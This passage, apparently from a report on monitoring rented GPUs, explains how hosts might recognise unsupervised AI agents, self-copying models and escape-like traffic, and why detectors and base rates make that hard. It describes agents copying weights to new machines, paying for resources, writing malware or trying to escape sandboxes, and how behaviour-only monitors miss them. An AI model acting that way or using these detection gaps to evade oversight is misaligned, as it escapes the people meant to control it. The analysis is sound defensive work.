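A break-in is easier to notice because the host can compare it with the container's earlier activity. Suppose a tenant has run a small website for three weeks on another host's machine. One night, an SSH connection arrives from an unfamiliar address, 54 GB of data follows, the container downloads the software for running a language model, and its idle GPU becomes busy. The host would have good reason to ask the marketplace to check with the tenant. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the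 tenant adding a chatbot to the site while staying with a friend.

Once the copy is running on the local GPU, its calls to the model stay on the loopback interface, so the host may see little until the copy uses the network for something else. In a chain like Palisade's, that could be another transfer, in which a machine that has received a model sends one of the same size to a third machine within an hour or so. Few ordinary jobs pass on a whole model they have just received, though file-sharing programs do, as do some clusters that pass the weights from one machine to the next at startup.

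The owners of the two machines could confirm a direct transfer by comparing flow records. Both sets of records would contain the same pair of public addresses, with nearly the same times and byte counts. But the owners usually don't know each other, and the marketplace's rules may forbid them to share or even keep such records. If the weights came from Hugging Face or went through a storage bucket, the two sets of records may contain no matching transfer.

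A marketplace can recognise a copy more easily if it supplied both machines, because it can check whether the same account rented them. Some platforms also have their own traffic records. In Palisade's chain, the provider Spheron supplied the machines in the United States and Finland, so it could in principle have seen both ends of the hop between them. The other two hops were each between machines from different providers.

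When both containers are on the same machine, as in most of Palisade's trials, a single host can see both ends of the transfer if it records traffic on the machine itself and not only at the router.

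## Deciding whether the traffic shows an agent

An agent can produce growing requests to a model API, wallet queries, a scan, a tunnel or a model-sized upload, but ordinary programs produce all of these too. Canale and Soulis argue that a host can't tell the two apart by measuring this traffic more closely if it looks only at how a program behaves and ignores the names of the services the program uses.

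### The behavioural-twin argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. Everything an observer can record about a running program is either identity or behaviour. Identity is any text that names a piece of software or a service, such as a domain, a publisher or a reserved address range. Behaviour is the rest, including which processes start which others, and the number, timing and size of connections.
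2. An agent can have a twin that behaves identically and isn't an agent. Take an agent that contacts a model API every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. Point the same program at a package index instead, and it becomes an ordinary automation script.
3. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input from both programs, so it must give the same answer for both.

Such a detector therefore either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin. Canale and Soulis themselves call this conclusion trivial. The open question is how closely real automation resembles real agents. For example, a package index doesn't reply one token at a time. Canale and Soulis concede that streamed replies, or a command that follows the end of each model response, might distinguish agents from automation. Both features count as behaviour, and the argument rules out neither.

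A host could observe that link between response and command only when the command uses the network.

Network delay can also make timing less useful for identifying agents. In *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, Nair and Kurup (2026) propose a priority lane for agents on office and home routers, with a classifier to catch other traffic falsely presented as agent traffic. When they added emulated network delay, one of the classifier's timing features stopped separating agents from people. The classifier caught all 20 impostors that looked like bulk transfers but missed six that copied the agents' pattern, which is roughly what the twin argument would lead us to expect. All of this traffic was synthetic, so the results don't show how often real programs would be mistaken for agents.

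*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studied how websites can recognise visiting agents. It recorded six agent frameworks on a live test site and found that no single feature identified them, but a classifier that combined request timing, TLS handshakes, HTTP requests and behaviour on the page separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. A GPU host would have only the timing and the handshakes, because unlike a website it can't read the requests or follow what a visitor does on the page.

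### The test on a Windows laptop

Canale and Soulis tested their argument with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine harmless workloads, including three twins and the five developer tasks used earlier as a baseline. They repeated every test five times.

Two simple rules used only structure. The first flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that held a connection on port 443 and had started a shell. The second flagged any program that met the same conditions. The paper's own tool, Agent Detector, also checked whether the remote service was a known model provider, and read the computer's settings and installed software. The table counts what each method flagged in most of the five runs.

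| Detector | Agents (of 12) | AI components (of 3) | Twins (of 3) | Other harmless workloads (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The other harmless workload that both rules flagged was an npm installation, which does start shells while it downloads. Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, because it found two of the agents in only three out of five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same tests.

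A host also couldn't use this method with network traffic alone, because Agent Detector ran on the same computer as the agents and could see which program had opened a connection and whether it had started a shell. One of the three AI components was a script that called Anthropic's API but had no tools. A host that saw only service names would have grouped that script with the agents.

The synthetic agents contacted real APIs with invalid keys and received only error messages, so their connections contained no streamed replies or growing conversations. The test therefore shows that simple rules about processes fail on twins, but not whether a detailed packet capture would fail too.

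### When one rental in a thousand is the one being looked for

Suppose that one rental in 1,000 contains an unsupervised agent, and that a detector finds 90% of those rentals and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for rented GPUs.

| | Rentals | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised agent | 100 | 90 |
| Anything else | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

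Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. This happens even though the detector isn't especially bad, because the other rentals are so numerous that even a small share of them sets off far more alarms than the unsupervised agents do.

Overlooking this is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be right. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and paper mills which suggests that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a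 Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that security researchers still had no clear idea how low false-alarm rates need to be.

Before any alarm, the odds that a rental contains an unsupervised agent are 1 to 999. An alarm from the scanning test is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely from an unsupervised agent as from another rental, so it raises the odds to 18 to 999. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 999. A detector that finds 90% of unsupervised agents would reach that ratio only if it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,100 of the other rentals.

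According to Cisco figures that Nair and Kurup cite, about 9% of connections to AI models send more data than they receive, compared with about 0.5% of ordinary web connections. This measured ratio is about 18, like the invented one, but it applies to single connections. A container that opens 1,000 ordinary connections should have about five that send more than they receive, even if it never uses a model.

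The ratios of several signals can be multiplied only if the signals are independent, meaning that among rentals of the same kind, one signal is no more common where another is present. Three independent signals with a ratio of 18 each would give a combined ratio of 5,832, which would raise the chance of an unsupervised agent to 85%.

Signals from agents are rarely independent. Suppose a detector first looks for growing requests to a model API, then for bursts of package downloads between those requests. An unsupervised agent shows the downloads 90% of the time. They are uncommon across all other rentals. However, most of the rentals that the first signal wrongly flagged are coding agents supervised by a user, and perhaps 60% of those show the downloads too. The second signal's likelihood ratio is therefore only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Multiplying it by the first signal's ratio of 18 gives 27,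 instead of the 324 we would get by treating the signals as independent, and the chance of an unsupervised agent is 2.6% instead of 24%.

### Agents are ordinary tenants now

Coding agents with a user in charge are no longer rare on GPU marketplaces. *Using Vast.ai with Agents*, part of Vast.ai's documentation, explains how a coding agent can find, rent, use and release a machine without its user's involvement. Vast.ai's images also include instruction files that Claude Code and similar tools read automatically when they run on the machine. A Vast.ai host who finds an agent in a container is therefore seeing a use that the marketplace supports and advertises.

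Runpod's *Developers need AI agent infrastructure now* (2026) reports that agents made more than half of the calls through its command-line tool in mid-August. Nearly 5% of active users reached the platform through an agent that month. Daniels (2026), in *What 1.2 million developers taught me about AI this year*, puts agents at 8% of Runpod's users and 24% of its revenue. Runpod sells services for agents and defines agent users generously, counting someone as one for the week after a single request from an agent. Its figures also describe who manages the rentals, not what runs inside them, since an agent can rent a GPU for a routine training job and a person can rent one to run an agent.

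Still, the figures make it plausible that one rental in 20 contains a supervised agent. In that case, 1,000 rentals would include 50 supervised agents and one unsupervised agent. Even a detector that flagged every agent and nothing else would raise 51 alarms, and only one of them, about 2%, would concern an unsupervised agent. That is hardly better than the crude detector. Better recognition of agents can't fix this, because the host would still have to tell which of the 51 agents had a person in charge.

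A host may care more about whether an agent is doing harm. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested 13 existing traffic classifiers on recorded traffic from agents at work, with addresses hidden. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so calling every run harmless would score 90.4% accuracy. All 13 classifiers scored over 90%, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

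Four classifiers caught nearly all the attacks on a website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Scans and web attacks produce unusual traffic, but the traffic from writing malware looks like that from any other coding. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better classifiers, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms. If one agent run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7% of this classifier's alarms would be correct. Li and colleagues recorded only agents, so their results don't show whether these classifiers can tell an agent from a training job.

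### The patterns side by side

The table lists the main patterns and which of three questions each bears on: whether a model is choosing the actions, whether a person is in charge, and whether the activity is permitted. Nobody has counted the innocent sources on real rentals, so the third column is a judgement based on how people use these machines.

| Pattern | What it shows | Commonest innocent source | Question it bears on |
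|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to a known model API | Something in the container uses a language model | A script that writes or grades training examples | Model: weakly |
| Growing requests with short, irregular gaps and other connections between them | Software is probably feeding results back to a model | A coding agent with its user in charge | Model: fairly strongly |
| No inbound SSH session for days | Nobody has logged in that way | A long training job | Person: very weakly |
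| Wallet queries or x402 payments | Software in the container can probably spend money | A trading bot or a paid data service | None directly |
| Long, quiet connection to a mining pool | The GPU is probably mining | A tenant who mines for profit | Permission: only if a rule forbids mining |
| Many failed connections to new addresses | Possibly a search for open services | A peer-to-peer node | Permission: strongly, once the host has ruled out such a node |
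| Thousands of short SSH connections to one server | Probably password guessing | A deployment script | Permission: strongly, if the server belongs to someone else |
| Long outgoing tunnel | The container has a private route to another machine | A shared demo or a way around an office firewall | Permission: weakly |
| Model-sized upload to a new address | Probably a copy of a model | A move to a cheaper GPU | Permission: weakly, unless a scan came first |

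Only one row in the table concerns whether a person is in charge, and its evidence is very weak. The patterns most relevant to whether the activity is permitted, such as port scanning and password guessing, hardly help determine whether a model is behind it, since people did both long before language models existed.

### A scan from a rendering job

In this invented case, tenant C's container has been rendering film frames for five days. At 02:10 on the sixth day, it starts trying to connect to port 22 on addresses it has never contacted, at about ten a second. By 02:30 it has tried 12,000 addresses, and 11,700 of them have refused the connection or not answered.

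This is almost certainly a scan. The sequential test would have raised an alarm within the first few addresses. A peer-to-peer node is a poor explanation because its peers wouldn't all use the SSH port.

C is also unlikely to have permission, because nobody can get consent from the owners of 12,000 random addresses. Some university groups scan the whole internet for research, but they normally use machines that identify them, unlike a rented rendering container.

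The scan is very weak evidence that a model is choosing the actions. If unsupervised agents were ten times as likely as other rentals to scan strangers' machines, the scan would raise the probability that this rental is one from 0.1% to about 1%. An intruder who has taken over the container is a likelier explanation, particularly after five days of ordinary work. The hour doesn't show that nobody is awake either, since C may live in another time zone or may have scheduled a script.

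The host should report the scan to the marketplace right away and leave the possible agent out of the report.

### A sequence that looks like an escape

Tenant D's rental, also invented, contains nothing as clear as C's scan, but it has several weaker patterns in a suggestive order.

| Time | Traffic |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | An inbound SSH session lasts 25 minutes. No others follow. |
| Monday 09:20 | The container downloads 54 GB from Hugging Face, and packages from npm and PyPI. |
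| Monday 09:35 | Calls to Anthropic's API begin and continue day and night. Requests grow from 20 kB to about 300 kB, drop, and grow again. The gaps last 2 to 40 seconds, some with downloads in them. |
| Tuesday 03:15 | The container contacts a data seller twice. The public ledger shows a 40-cent payment to the seller a few seconds later. |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The container sends 54 GB over SSH to an address it has never contacted. |
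| Wednesday 11:40 | Short exchanges with the new address follow, and the calls to Anthropic stop. |

Every line fits an ordinary job as well as it fits an escape. D could have asked a coding agent to retrain a model, given it a few dollars for data, and moved the result to a cheaper GPU on Wednesday. The same lines could come from an agent that set itself up, paid for what it needed, copied a model to another machine and left.

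An agent is very probably involved under either explanation. The requests grow in size and then drop, as they do when a harness shortens a long conversation. The gaps between requests are too short for a person typing, and no visitors connect to the container, as they would if it hosted a chat website. A fixed script could produce similar traffic, but over two days it would probably start to repeat itself.

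Whether D is supervising the agent is much less clear. D hasn't logged in over SSH since Monday morning, but could be following the work through Slack or a remote-control feature. The payment at 03:15 shows only that the software was able to pay, and perhaps allowed to.

Nothing in the table breaks an obvious rule. The upload is the most worrying line, but no scan or series of failed logins came before it. The container apparently already had the new machine's address and a working key, as one would expect if D, or an agent working for D, had rented that machine. The order of events adds little evidence, because anyone who moves a job to another machine sets up, works, uploads and tests in that order.

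The host could make the case look far stronger through careless arithmetic. Suppose it guesses that the growing calls are 18 times as likely from an unsupervised agent as from other rentals, the lack of SSH sessions 3 times, the payment 5 times and the upload 4 times. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,080, and the chance of an unsupervised agent comes out at 52%.

Most of that product comes from comparing D with tenants who have no agent. Once the calls have made an agent likely, the right comparison is with supervised agents, which outnumber unsupervised ones by 50 to 1 in the earlier example. The lack of SSH sessions might be twice as likely with an unsupervised agent as with a supervised one, and the payment and the upload might each be 1.5 times as likely. These ratios multiply to 4.5, which gives a chance of about 8% that D's agent is unsupervised.

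The host should do nothing to D's rental. It can reasonably keep the flow records it would have kept anyway, in case the other machine's owner complains.

### Matching the response to the evidence

*Keeping records* is enough when the host sees one weak pattern, or several that fit ordinary use, as with D. Within legal and marketplace limits, the host can note the time and the reason for its interest, and delete the records on the usual date.

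*Asking the tenant* makes sense when a change in traffic is hard to explain and the tenant would want to know about it, such as a 54 GB upload from a container that had sent only short chat replies. The host, or the marketplace on its behalf, can describe the transfer and ask whether the tenant expected it. This accuses nobody and may alert the tenant to a break-in. But a reply doesn't prove that a person is in charge, because an agent with access to the tenant's messages could have written it.

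*Reporting to the marketplace* is right when the traffic is probably harming someone, as in C's case.

*Limiting the rental* can stop the harm with little disruption to the tenant. If the contract allows it, the host could block outgoing connections to port 22 from C's container. The scan would stop, and the rendering could continue unless it also needed that port.

*Ending the rental* is the last resort, for an ongoing attack that the host can't block separately. The marketplace should normally make that decision.

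*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* gives some support for waiting when the evidence is weak. It models how long to wait before acting on an intrusion signal, given that few users are intruders. In simulations, a simple waiting-time rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting would suit D's rental, which is hurting nobody and where another day of traffic might help decide the case. It is harder to justify for C's container, which scans another 600 addresses every minute.

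Canale and Soulis designed their office detector to inform people and never to block them. It shows the user a notice with the company's AI policy and records that the user has accepted it. They argue that blocking pushes people towards tools the company can't see. A marketplace could face the same problem if tenants lost rentals because of visible calls to a model API, since they could send the calls through a VPN and hosts would know less.

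### What false alarms cost tenants

If a host used the hypothetical detector and ended every flagged rental, it would end 55 other rentals for each unsupervised agent it stopped. A tenant who rents four GPUs at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every six hours could lose up to $48 of computing each time a rental was ended, and perhaps miss a deadline. If the container was running a chatbot, the tenant's customers would lose the service too.

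Investigating a false alarm can also harm a renter's privacy, even if the host never interferes with the rental. D had done nothing wrong, but to judge the case, the host looked up a payment on a public ledger, which may have revealed D's wallet and every other payment made from it.

Traffic can also reveal information about an agent's user. Zhang and colleagues identified agents in encrypted traffic, then used them to guess which of 12 occupational groups each user belonged to. For simulated users, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a study of 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%. Canale and Soulis point out that even their detector, which never reads content, builds a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

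For these reasons, a host shouldn't run an agent detector on every rental. If the host looks closely only after a complaint or a clear sign of an attack, it examines far fewer innocent tenants. The base rate of serious harm is also higher among the rentals it does examine than among rentals in general.

### What other hosts and the marketplace could add

Hosts with similar machines could replace many of the guesses in this section with measured rates by pooling counts, such as how many rentals called a model API or uploaded more than 50 GB to a new address. They wouldn't have to share any tenant's flow records, although some marketplaces' rules may forbid even the counting. The hosts would still need to know which rentals contained agents, and they could learn that only from tenants who agreed to tell them.

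Pooling flow records could reveal activity that no single host can see. Suppose someone rents 30 containers on different hosts, and each one tries three unused addresses and stops. Three failures are too few to set off the sequential test, so no host gets an alarm, even though the containers have made 90 failed attempts in total. But adding up failures from unrelated tenants would produce constant false alarms, so the hosts would have to know that the 30 rentals belong together, and they usually can't. Sharing a list of suspicious tenants would also spread one host's mistake to all the others.

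The marketplace can link the rentals through the account that paid for them. Its records can also help show whether a person is in charge, which is hard to tell from traffic. Runpod can tell which calls to its platform carry an agent's tag, and it found that over 98% of the users whose agents made requests had also used the platform by hand in the same week. New Runpod accounts have a spending limit of $80 an hour that only a human can raise. Recent manual activity on an account is therefore some evidence that a person is still involved, and months of only agent requests would be a reason to check.

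These records have gaps too. An agent tag identifies only software that sends one, and a homemade script may not. Someone could steal an account and use it by hand, which would look like normal human supervision. A verified card shows who pays, but the cardholder may have handed the account to an agent months ago and forgotten about it. The marketplace would still have to contact the cardholder to find out whether they can explain what the container is doing and stop it.
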